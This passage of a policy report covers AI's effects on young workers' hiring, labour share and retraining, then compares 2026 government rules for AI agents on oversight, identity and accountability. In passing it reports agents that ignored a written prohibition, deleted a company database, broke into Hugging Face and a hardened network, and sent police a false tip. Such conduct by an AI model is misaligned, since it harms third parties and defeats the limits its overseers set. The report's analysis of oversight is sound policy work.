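Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women, so the survey mostly reflects the views of keen AI users in well-paid jobs. Their predictions about themselves and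 their junior colleagues may still be right.

### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for those junior workers in ADP's payroll records. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

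They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (an index of 89 instead of 110). The same calculation gave 15% on data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

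Firms mostly produced the shortfall by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing written knowledge, which is most of what graduates bring to a first job, than knowledge gained through practice.

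These patterns are descriptive and do not establish a cause. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. High interest rates are the leading rival explanation, because they hit technology and finance hardest. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computing jobs are excluded.

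The British evidence in the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) is more mixed. McKinsey found that job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations and by 21% in the least exposed. A King's College London study found that adverts fell by an extra 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure, but returned to their original level after about 20 months. A Danish study that linked individual workers' AI use to their records detected no effect on earnings or hours, and the Yale Budget Lab found that the American mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. The assessment points out that exposure only measures whether AI could do a job's tasks, and that a firm may never have tried using it for them.

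*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents directed by the company's staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Tencent Technology's Chinese-language summary of the study, juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while the company tripled in size. A company growing that fast might want experienced people anyway, but about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in an internal survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

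According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), The Guardian quoted researchers who questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, with Anthropic expected to list on the stock market. A report that Anthropic's agents are reducing jobs for graduates would be an odd advertisement, though. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists also interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. They heard of reduced hiring but few layoffs, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI.

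Most workplaces have not gone that far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it every day. With daily use that low, AI is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall among young workers, unless many employers are hiring less because of what they expect AI to do.

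### A smaller share for labour

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, wages and benefits would make up a falling share of national income. That share is at a record low. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts it at 53% for the second quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports a narrower measure, employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, at 49.6% in the third quarter.

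The labor share has been falling slowly since about 2000, and economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The AI boom could also lower it without agents replacing any workers, because chip makers and cloud companies earn large profits with relatively few staff. The missing young workers are too few and too poorly paid to change the share much. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations earned 2% of all wages, an assumed figure, a 19% shortfall in their employment would lower a 53% share by about 0.2 percentage points.

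### What retraining has achieved

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) pooled more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people around the world. On average the programmes had little effect in the first year and more after two or three years, and those that taught skills had larger late gains. American results for general retraining are weaker. In a randomised evaluation that the research firm Mathematica ran for the Labor Department, jobseekers who could get federal money for training earned no more over 30 months than those who could not. One-to-one help from employment staff did raise earnings. Congress has since replaced the law behind those programmes, and the department now promotes using money from the new law for AI skills.

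Results improve when trainers prepare people for particular jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of American schemes that screened applicants, trained them for a specific industry and helped them find work in it. Participants' earnings rose by at least a tenth, and in the best cases by a third or more. Screening limits how many people such schemes can serve. They also rely on employers knowing which workers they will need in a year or two, which AI makes harder to predict.

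Hyman studied American workers who had lost their jobs to imports (*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, 2018). The government assigned applications for aid to strict and lenient investigators more or less at random, so he could compare similar workers who did and did not receive it. Recipients, many of whom retrained, earned about $50,000 more over the following decade, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of it.

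Skill in using AI may lose its value faster. Suppose an office worker's knowledge of one AI product is worth £1,000 in its first year, and each year's new products make half of it obsolete. That knowledge is worth £2,000 in total, compared with £20,000 if it kept its value over a twenty-year career. A 20-minute course is worth taking in either case, but someone who gave up six months' wages to learn the product would not earn them back.

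The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, though the earliest users may have been the most able. Much of that advantage probably comes from knowing how to phrase requests, break up a job and correct a draft. Those skills matter less when an agent needs only one prompt to write an article. The ability to judge the article should stay valuable for longer. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge. When Anthropic asked users in a survey what AI would never be able to do, they most often named work that needs judgment and an understanding of context.

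People usually develop that judgment in junior jobs, by doing routine work while somebody experienced corrects them. A British course can teach a school-leaver to draft a letter with AI, but it can't give her the three years of practice and correction that would teach her to recognise a good one. If employers stop hiring junior staff, they will eventually run short of the senior staff whom AI complements, but each employer would prefer a competitor to pay for the training. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that the workforce specialist Rachel Lipson has called for policies that would help people early in their careers even if the shock from AI turns out to be limited. Paid apprenticeships fit that description better than literacy courses, and Britain is developing some.

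Training also doesn't change the balance of power between workers and employers. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) noted that the White House plan, unlike the Biden administration's approach, omits discrimination, pay and other legal issues that can arise when employers use AI. Existing employment law still applies, but a clerk who learns to run an agent has no claim to a share of the savings, and a course on writing prompts does little for a warehouse worker scheduled and scored by software.

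### How long AI might go on assisting

Anthropic's economists have modelled three paths to 2030, which Brown summarises. The figures for output compare each path with a United States without AI.

| Scenario | Tasks that AI performs or assists | Economic output | Unemployment | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little change | Little change |
| Substantial | 12%, mostly replacing workers | 8.3% higher | 4.6% | About 4% lower |
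| Extreme | Nearly a third, mostly replacing workers | 32% higher | Nearly 12% | More than 20% lower |

On the middle path, AI mostly replaces workers in the tasks it does, so the strategies' assumption fails, yet unemployment stays within its usual range. A government watching only the headline unemployment rate would wrongly conclude that the assumption had held. The model leaves out recessions and robots. Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the country is on.

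History supports the expectation that AI will keep assisting workers. Offices take years to reorganise, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue, and earlier waves of technology created work that nobody had forecast. Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it, an effect called the Jevons paradox after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. If claimants brought the advice charity three times as many cases, it would need 12 advisers instead of ten, even with an agent doing six of every ten tasks.

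This adjustment takes time. Fortune (2026) reported a tension inside Anthropic, whose economist Peter McCrory had explained why AI had not killed jobs while its chief executive was warning that AI is moving faster than any earlier general technology. New tasks have to appear faster than agents learn to do them. The charity's advisers gained two tasks, checking what the agent sent and correcting the office's file, but a better agent could do both. If it did, the caseload needed to keep ten advisers would rise from 1,667 back to 2,500. If the agent then learned to choose the grounds of appeal, the required caseload would reach 3,333, and by then claimants might be using their own agents instead of calling the charity.

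Whether AI assists or replaces a worker probably depends most on whether the job still requires a person to be present. An adviser has to sit with a frightened claimant at a hearing, and a tribunal may insist on a human representative, but a purchasing clerk has no such protection. The UK government's review, using estimates from the International Monetary Fund, classes 35% of British workers as highly exposed to AI in jobs where it is likely to complement them, and 32% as highly exposed in jobs where it is more likely to take over their tasks. The officials warn that nobody has thoroughly tested such measures against what happens to real jobs.

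### Sharing the gains

In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. (The 60% is measured differently from the record low of 53%.) Because the economy is 32% larger, workers together receive 0.45 × 1.32, or 59%, of what total income would have been without AI, almost the same as the 60% they would have received. Nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital.

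AI companies have suggested several ways to spread the gains from AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the study of Anthropic's own workforce recommends that technology employers give their workers shares. That would help people who already have jobs at successful technology companies, but not the graduates those companies did not hire, who have had the clearest losses so far.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that governments might take about 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models and redistribute it. On the $100 billion a year that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic, that tax would raise $3 billion, or about $18 for each American worker. Revenue would be far higher in the extreme scenario, but even $1 trillion a year would yield only $30 billion in tax. The 15 points of income that workers lose in that scenario would be worth $6.7 trillion a year.

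Altman made a much larger proposal in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Big American companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, owners of private land would pay the same rate in cash, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. For example, if the companies were worth $60 trillion, their share of the levy would be $1.5 trillion a year. The levy would also dilute existing shareholders, including pension funds, by 2.5% every year, so it would be harder to get through Congress than Amodei's tax.

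The idea has begun to reach more official circles. In December 2026 a bipartisan American task force, organised by a policy group and the chip maker NVIDIA, issued 19 recommendations on AI and work, covering support for workers and the distribution of gains. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the task force wants government, employers and others to design or implement them, ideally within 12 to 24 months.

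All of these schemes would suit the United States better than most countries with a national AI strategy. The US government can levy shares from OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies. If a British council stopped funding advisers and paid OpenAI or Anthropic for agents instead, the Treasury would lose the advisers' income tax and could tax only whatever profit the company reported in Britain.

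## Rules governments have since written for agents

In 2026 several governments published rules or guidance specifically about AI agents, mostly as separate documents that left their national AI strategies unchanged. The table compares five of these publications, and its last column lists the assumptions each one does most to correct.

| Instrument | Who it is for | Force | Main content | What it repairs |
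|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, January 2026, revised in May | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Limits on access, points for human approval, an identity for each agent, testing | Human oversight, bounded tasks and accountability |
| American standards initiative and identity paper, February 2026 | Companies, public agencies and standards bodies | Voluntary | Ways to identify agents, limit their authority and log their actions | Accountability, inside one organisation |
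| Australia's addendum on agentic AI | Government teams | Internal to government | Definitions, three modes of oversight, rollback and shutdown | Human oversight |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies, and AI developers that volunteer | Binding on agencies only | Early government access to advanced models; priority for prosecuting crimes that use AI | Accountability, for deliberate crimes |
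| China's guidelines, May 2026 | Officials and industry | Policy document from three national bodies | Standardised use and orderly development of agents | The description of AI, which now starts from autonomy |

### Singapore's guide for companies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework covers four areas: limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and telling users what they need to know. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

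IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent once a company has many. It advises companies to require human approval at significant points, such as payments, permanent deletions, outgoing messages and unusual behaviour. One example it gives of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. An order for 400 boxes of hinges from a joinery that usually buys four is a much clearer case, so a purchasing agent built on this advice would have stopped and asked the owner.

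Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, shows how to choose those points. It scored each type of IT support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. Engineers handle the remaining 10% themselves. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated work every two weeks.

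This kind of sorting reduces the reviewing, but it may not be enough. If the same shares applied to the official whose fifty agents propose 15,000 actions a day, she would have to approve 4,500 of them. At two minutes each, that is a day's work for more than 21 officials. The office could lower the number of approvals only by letting agents do more on their own or by running fewer of them.

IMDA also recommends measuring whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how fast they answer. This partly meets Ben Green's demand that agencies show their form of human oversight works. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, though, since the agent's proposals may be good. A company could test reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong request and counting how many reviewers catch it, much as Dratsch and colleagues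 did with breast scans.

IMDA prefers to limit agents with controls that ordinary software enforces rather than with written instructions, which an agent may forget or get around. Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a written prohibition in the British replays of the July security test. IMDA also warns that some tasks suit a conventional program with fixed steps better than an agent. Using such a program is the simplest way to keep a task within limits.

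The advice suits large companies best. MSD, a drug maker with 75,000 employees, by default confines each supplier's agent to that supplier's own product, so that it cannot act freely across MSD's data. IMDA tells companies that buy agents to ask suppliers for logs and for access keys with limited permissions, and to consider an alternative or a more limited use if the supplier cannot provide them. The joinery could ask for these, but it has little bargaining power, so in practice it would have to use the agent for less.

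### How an agent gets an identity

Many controls on agents depend on knowing which agent did what and for whom. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on that problem. Its February 2026 announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, set out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agent security and identity.

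Twelve days earlier, NIST had invited comments on a paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about applying existing login standards to agents. Suppose a welfare office runs an agent that asks clinics for missing medical reports. With the standards NIST is considering and the practices IMDA recommends, its identity would work like this:

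1. The office registers the agent. It gives the agent a unique identifier in a central register and records which employee or department answers for it.
2. A server grants the agent limited authority by issuing a token, a small signed file that lists what the agent may do, where, and until when. For one claimant, the token might let it read one case file and send one request to one clinic within ten minutes. An employee cannot give the agent access that she doesn't have herself.
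3. The agent proves who it is. It holds a secret number, called a private key, which it never sends to anyone. It uses the key to sign each request, and the clinic's computer checks the signature against a matching public key. A thief who copied the token without the private key could not produce a valid signature.
4. The office and the clinic log the request under the agent's identifier, along with the employee for whom it acted.
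5. If something goes wrong, the office cancels the identifier and stops issuing tokens to the agent.

The last step may not take effect at once, because some services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired. After the office cuts it off, an agent that acts every two seconds could take up to 1,800 more actions on a one-hour token, or 150 on a five-minute token. A service that checks the register before each action prevents these extra actions but adds a delay.

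Delegation makes identity harder. When an agent starts another agent, the safe rule is that authority can only shrink:

authority of the new agent = what the person may do ∩ what the first agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that the new agent gets only the permissions that appear on all three lists. Suppose an employee can read and change case files, her agent can only read them, and the new agent's task is to find one date in one file. The new agent gets permission to read that one file and nothing else. Under this rule, the forty agents that one instruction can produce would never have more power in total than the first agent had.

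According to IMDA, the rule is difficult to apply with current systems. They are mostly designed for one user with fixed permissions, so they work poorly with chains of agents or an agent that serves several people. If a manager may see salaries and a clerk may not, an agent that works for both needs a separate token for each. It must also keep separate memories, or a salary it read for the manager could appear in an answer to the clerk.

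### Where identity fails

The benefits claimant gave her agent her own login, so the welfare office's computers treated everything it did as her own action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about poor security habits, reports that people now commonly share passwords with agents. It also explains that consumer cases are the hardest because the organisation has little control over someone else's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

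Booth and colleagues leave this problem for later, starting with agents that a company runs inside its own systems and excluding external agents from untrusted sources. This makes their project manageable, but it leaves out both the claimant's agent and the model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police could have refused messages from any sender without a verified identity, but then they would also have turned away people who will only report a murder anonymously.

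A register lists only the agents that someone chose to register. The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer had no verifiable identity, and someone who wants to use an agent for harassment will not apply for one. Companies can also lose track of their own agents, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. For example, an employee may set up an agent for one project and then leave, while the agent keeps its access.

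Agents' credentials can also be copied. Many developers give agents a fixed access key that works for months, and any program that has the key can use it. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which would probably have stopped a coding agent from deleting a database at PocketOS. If someone copies an entire agent, including its private key, two programs can act under one name, and the log does not show which one did what. Booth and colleagues ask whether developers should tie each identity to particular hardware, which would make a copy useless on another machine.

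Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, already uses hardware to control the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against that list and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay in the protected area, and the agent sees only reference numbers, so it cannot leak the underlying data. The scheme works because payroll is a bounded task and the head of human resources knows nearly everything the agent will need before it starts, whereas nobody could have written such a list for the benefits appeal.

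Even a perfect identity system shows only that an agent had permission. The claimant's agent had permission to send attachments when it sent the clinic's whole file. Fu Xinhua, a law professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, makes a related point about data protection, reported in Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026). Nobody can settle at the outset which data a task needs, because new information keeps arriving while the agent works and shapes its next steps.

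Asking a person whenever the agent needs more access is a poor remedy. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading, so the log records human approvals that mean very little. AI companies are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve a sequence of actions at once. These should mean fewer requests, but they have the weakness of any plan approved in advance.

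### What NIST has produced so far

When NIST launched the initiative, it promised guidelines and other products "in the months ahead". The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's writers. The institute's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of those comments, opened an online hub and begun collecting feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not yet published the practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as the main product, which is to include working examples built in the centre's laboratory.

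About nine months passed between the paper and the talk. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they grew nearly sixfold. That growth matters less for identity than for other rules, because a login standard doesn't depend on how capable the user is. Much of the work builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing tokens that dates from 2012. NIST also points out that organisations can issue short-lived, narrow credentials without waiting for new standards. The delay does the most harm where no standard exists, mainly in dealings between strangers.

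### Australia's three kinds of oversight

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which guides the federal government's use of technology, distinguishes three ways of overseeing agents that other governments tend to blur. With a human in the loop, a person approves sensitive actions beforehand, such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. With a human on the loop, a person watches in real time and can pause or override the agent. With a human out of the loop, people audit the work periodically and check samples afterwards.

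Promises written in these terms can be tested, unlike Canada's promise to keep people in charge of "meaningful decisions". In the Australian agency's example, an agent needs prior approval to stop a disability pension, so an official who lets an agent do so without approval has departed from that example. Utah's acne pilot also fits these terms, since it starts with a human in the loop and then moves to a human out of the loop.

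The agency is less careful about how people would stop an agent. It expects agents' actions to be reversible, but nobody can reverse a payment that the recipient has spent or an email that a journalist has read. It also describes a "supervisor agent" that pauses for approvals and triggers a rollback or a kill switch when the system crosses a set threshold. This is sensible engineering because software can react faster than a person, but the person then oversees the supervisor and depends on whoever chose the threshold.

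The agency's definitions are also inconsistent. It defines an AI agent as software that carries out actions through tools, then adds that many agents only make predictions or recommendations. It uses "agentic AI" for coordinated agents or AI systems, whereas Singapore's term also covers a single agent. The CSIS analysts found similar inconsistency among companies. Under voluntary guidance, unclear definitions mostly cause confusion, but a government with a compulsory register would have to decide whether an agent that starts 39 others counts as one entry or 40.

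### An American order about models and criminals

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals first with the most advanced AI models. Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

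The order adds less than it might seem to, because NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order puts the Treasury in charge, working with the defence and homeland security departments, and focuses on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. The researchers see this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model's goals match human values, to AI security. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

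Early access lets officials test a model, but somebody else later makes it an agent by giving it tools, permissions and a goal. Thirty days with GPT-6.2 Astra would not have shown how a particular bank's purchasing agent built on it would behave. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also argues that many existing test methods suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods, deal with people and other systems, and pursue open-ended goals. Still, the British tests that found a model breaking into a hardened network were of this general kind, so early access could give defenders a useful warning about hacking.

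The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that this priority covers using agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal purposes, and that the order creates no new offences.

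The tool framing works well when someone intends the crime. A thief who sends an agent to steal customer records is using an instrument, and he shouldn't escape liability because the software chose the method. The order does little about harm that nobody intended. The main American hacking law generally requires a person to have accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted 700 agents to break into Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to use that law, and Hugging Face would have to rely on a civil claim.

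### China's guidelines

China tied its agent rules most closely to its national strategy. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines to carry out the State Council's "AI plus" opinions (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The business magazine Caixin sees the guidelines as a supporting document for the target of more than 70% use of smart devices and agents by 2027, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

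The State Council had mentioned agents in 2025, but the risks it listed were mostly those of chatbots. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* argues that the guidelines are the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right, rather than as another language model application. Earlier rules focused on generated content, model registration and data compliance. The new definition of an agent starts from autonomous perception and memory, which are left out when AI is treated as a tool.

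However, the definition is broad. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's press Q&A on the guidelines, *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), an official gave phone assistants as a leading example, alongside cloud-based agents. The 70% target therefore remains as loose as it was in 2025.

Chinese officials have also kept part of the older view of AI as a tool. *China's new AI rules*, an analysis by the lawyer Zhao, groups the rules on agents with two other developments in July 2026, one on ethics and one on AI that imitates people. She finds the same principle in all three, that AI should assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them. An agent that takes over a purchasing clerk's work assists the employer, but the principle doesn't help much in deciding whether the clerk's interests count.

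### A responsible person at the end of the chain

Apart from China's guidelines, these documents leave the national strategies unchanged. One advantage is that governments can revise separate guides quickly. IMDA took four months to produce the second version of its guide, whereas Canada's adoption target runs for eight years. But budgets and targets still follow the strategies. In its 2025 plan, the White House tells agencies to give staff access to advanced language models, and NIST's voluntary work does not oblige those agencies to register the agents that staff then build. Singapore's good advice on setting an agent's permissions does not change what a British worker learns on a 20-minute course.

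Like the strategies, the separate documents hold humans accountable for what agents do, and in that sense they still treat the agent as somebody else's instrument. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, stresses that "humans are ultimately accountable". NIST wants to link an agent's actions to a human identity, and the American order aims to find a person to prosecute.

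In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that policymakers have not gone far enough. They say officials still treat AI as a tool added to the internet, even though agents change who acts through it. They compare AI agents to estate agents and insurance brokers, who act for others with incomplete information and may serve them badly without meaning to. They want a new layer of the internet that protects human agency.

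NIST wants each agent to have its own name, powers and record of conduct, which nobody gives a spreadsheet, and this is some reason to see agents as more than tools. But companies have long issued credentials to ordinary programs that run unattended, so a login doesn't make an agent more than a tool. The larger change is in the role the documents give people. In the older strategies, someone reads an output, whereas under IMDA's and NIST's approach, someone decides beforehand what an agent may do and answers for it afterwards. That is more realistic for an official with fifty agents, but it also makes it easier to name a responsible person who had no practical chance of preventing the harm. IMDA's rules also allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, so an investigator may have to follow several links before reaching a person.

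In their Brookings assessment, *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, Signé and Yee Amezaga want governments to look beyond a model's output. As Huxiu summarises their argument, the questions that matter are what the system did, why it had permission, and who should answer for it. They recommend checking agents at several points while they run, with monitoring, escalation to people and a remedy for anyone harmed. Huxiu reasonably cautions that such checks depend on rules written in advance. The checks will catch an agent that calls a forbidden service but may miss one that reaches a bad result by permitted steps, and the checking software needs supervision too.

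Agents with different owners also deal with each other, as the joinery's agent did with the supplier's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, based on a workshop it held with Brookings, warns that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when AI systems interact. IMDA describes some of these risks, such as competing companies' pricing agents settling on higher prices without being told to collude. This could happen even if each company had registered its agent, limited its powers and kept perfect logs.

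Signé and Yee Amezaga also point to people who neither build nor use an agent but are affected by its decisions. Most of the instruments address developers, deployers and users. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also includes ways to seek review of an agent's actions, but a claimant could use them only if she knew an agent had handled her file.

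## Which provisions would survive

The 2026 rules for agents left most national AI strategies unchanged, so officials are still funding provisions that ministers designed for AI as a tool. Some of these would work just as well if agents did much of the work, while others would waste money or do harm.

One way to sort them is to ask which of the four assumptions a provision needs: that a person starts and supervises the work, that each use has a bounded task, that someone is accountable for the result, and that AI augments workers instead of replacing them. The next step is to ask whether the provision would still serve its aim if that assumption failed. There are four possible verdicts:

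- **Holds as written.** The provision serves its aim whether or not the assumptions are true.
- **Holds if amended.** It does some good as it stands, and an added condition would restore most of the rest.
- **Fails.** It does little for its aim and needs a replacement.
- **Works against its aim.** The more faithfully officials carry it out, the harder the aim becomes to reach.

The table applies the test to fourteen provisions from the White House and UK government plans. The verdicts are editorial judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence on agents differently could change several of them. They apply to a future in which agents spread into ordinary offices.

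| Provision | Assumption it needs | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and energy projects (US); twentyfold growth in public computing by 2030 (UK) | None | Holds as written | Agents need at least as much computing as chatbots |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None | Holds as written | Its staff already test what models do when they act alone |
| Research on interpretability and control (US) | None | Holds as written | It matters more when people can't watch each step |
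| Up to £500 million for British AI companies (UK) | None | Holds as written | A stake in these companies gains value if income moves from workers to owners |
| Scientific and public datasets (both) | Bounded tasks, for restricted data | Holds if amended | Officials approve a person and a project, but an agent chooses its own steps |
| AI incident response (US) | Accountability | Holds if amended | Victims may not know that an agent was involved, or whose it was |
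| Regulatory sandboxes (both) | Bounded tasks | Holds if amended | A new connection or model can make the trial results out of date |
| Inventory of AI uses (US) | Bounded tasks | Holds if amended | An entry gives a purpose, but not what the agent can open or change |
| Language models for federal staff (US) | Supervision | Holds if amended | Staff can build agents that nobody has registered |
| Labour-market monitoring (both) | Augmentation | Holds if amended | Nobody has committed to act on bad news |
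| Rapid retraining (US) | Augmentation | Holds if amended | It is for people who lose jobs, and the clearest losses are among people who never got one |
| AI courses for ten million workers (UK) | Supervision and augmentation | Fails | A short lesson in drafting doesn't teach anyone to set an agent's limits |
| Becoming the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 (UK) | Supervision and accountability | Works against its aim | The quickest way to adopt agents is to skip the checks |
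| Permanent automation of military workflows (US) | Bounded tasks | Works against its aim | The people who could take over leave, and the model may change or disappear |

The test shows only whether a provision depends on treating AI as a tool, so a provision can pass it and still be a poor use of money. The British fund is an example. If its £500 million grew tenfold and paid out 5% a year, it would bring in £250 million annually. Income tax raises roughly £300 billion a year, so a 1% fall in receipts would cost the Treasury twelve times that amount.

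### Repairs that cost little

The White House wants large electricity users to find ways to use less power when the grid is under strain, and agents could make this provision work better than its drafters expected. People want a chatbot's answer within seconds, but an agent whose work is due the next morning can do it overnight. If 40% of the work in a 100-megawatt data centre could wait, its operator could free 40 megawatts during the evening peak.

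Provisions for open datasets need no change, because anyone may use the data for anything, but provisions for restricted datasets do. Britain and the medical charity Wellcome have committed up to £600 million to a single access point for health records, and the White House proposes secure computing environments where researchers can use restricted federal data. Both suit agents if the agents work inside the secure environment and a person or a fixed program checks what leaves it. Approving researchers' stated projects is a weaker safeguard, because they may not know which records their agents will combine.

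The American provision on incident response directs security chiefs to consult their agency's AI officer. That helps when the agency's own system fails, but the AI officer knows nothing about an agent run by someone outside the agency. An amendment could require companies that discover their agents have entered someone's systems to notify that party within 72 hours. Companies would also have to search their agents' records regularly, because a deadline that starts at discovery would have done little for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent them a false tip.

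Sandboxes need a rule that requires a new trial when a product's model or connections change. The second phase of the British medicines regulator's sandbox, for example, covers AI assistants that help doctors with paperwork and notes but may also give medical advice or suggest diagnoses. A trial of the note-taking would reveal little about the diagnoses.

Each entry in the American inventory could list the agent's permissions, its model and the official responsible for it. If this took two hours for each of the roughly 1,700 entries, the total would be 3,400 hours, less than a year's work for two people. These details matter more because the White House also wants agencies to copy successful uses from one another. An agency that copied an agent from its description alone might give it permissions that the original never had.

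The retraining provision has a narrower flaw. Under the White House plan, the Labor Department would help states identify "eligible dislocated workers", meaning people who have lost jobs, which leaves out graduates whom no firm has hired. Officials could include them through the plan's pilot programmes, which can cover changing requirements for entry-level roles. The training would also have to prepare people for particular jobs with employers who are hiring, since general retraining has a weak record.

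### A race to adopt

British ministers want the country to adopt AI faster than any other G7 member. There are reasonable arguments for speed. The White House thinks AI is falling short of its potential more because of slow adoption, especially in large organisations, than because of any shortage of models. A country that waits may also lose business to competitors that adopt AI sooner.

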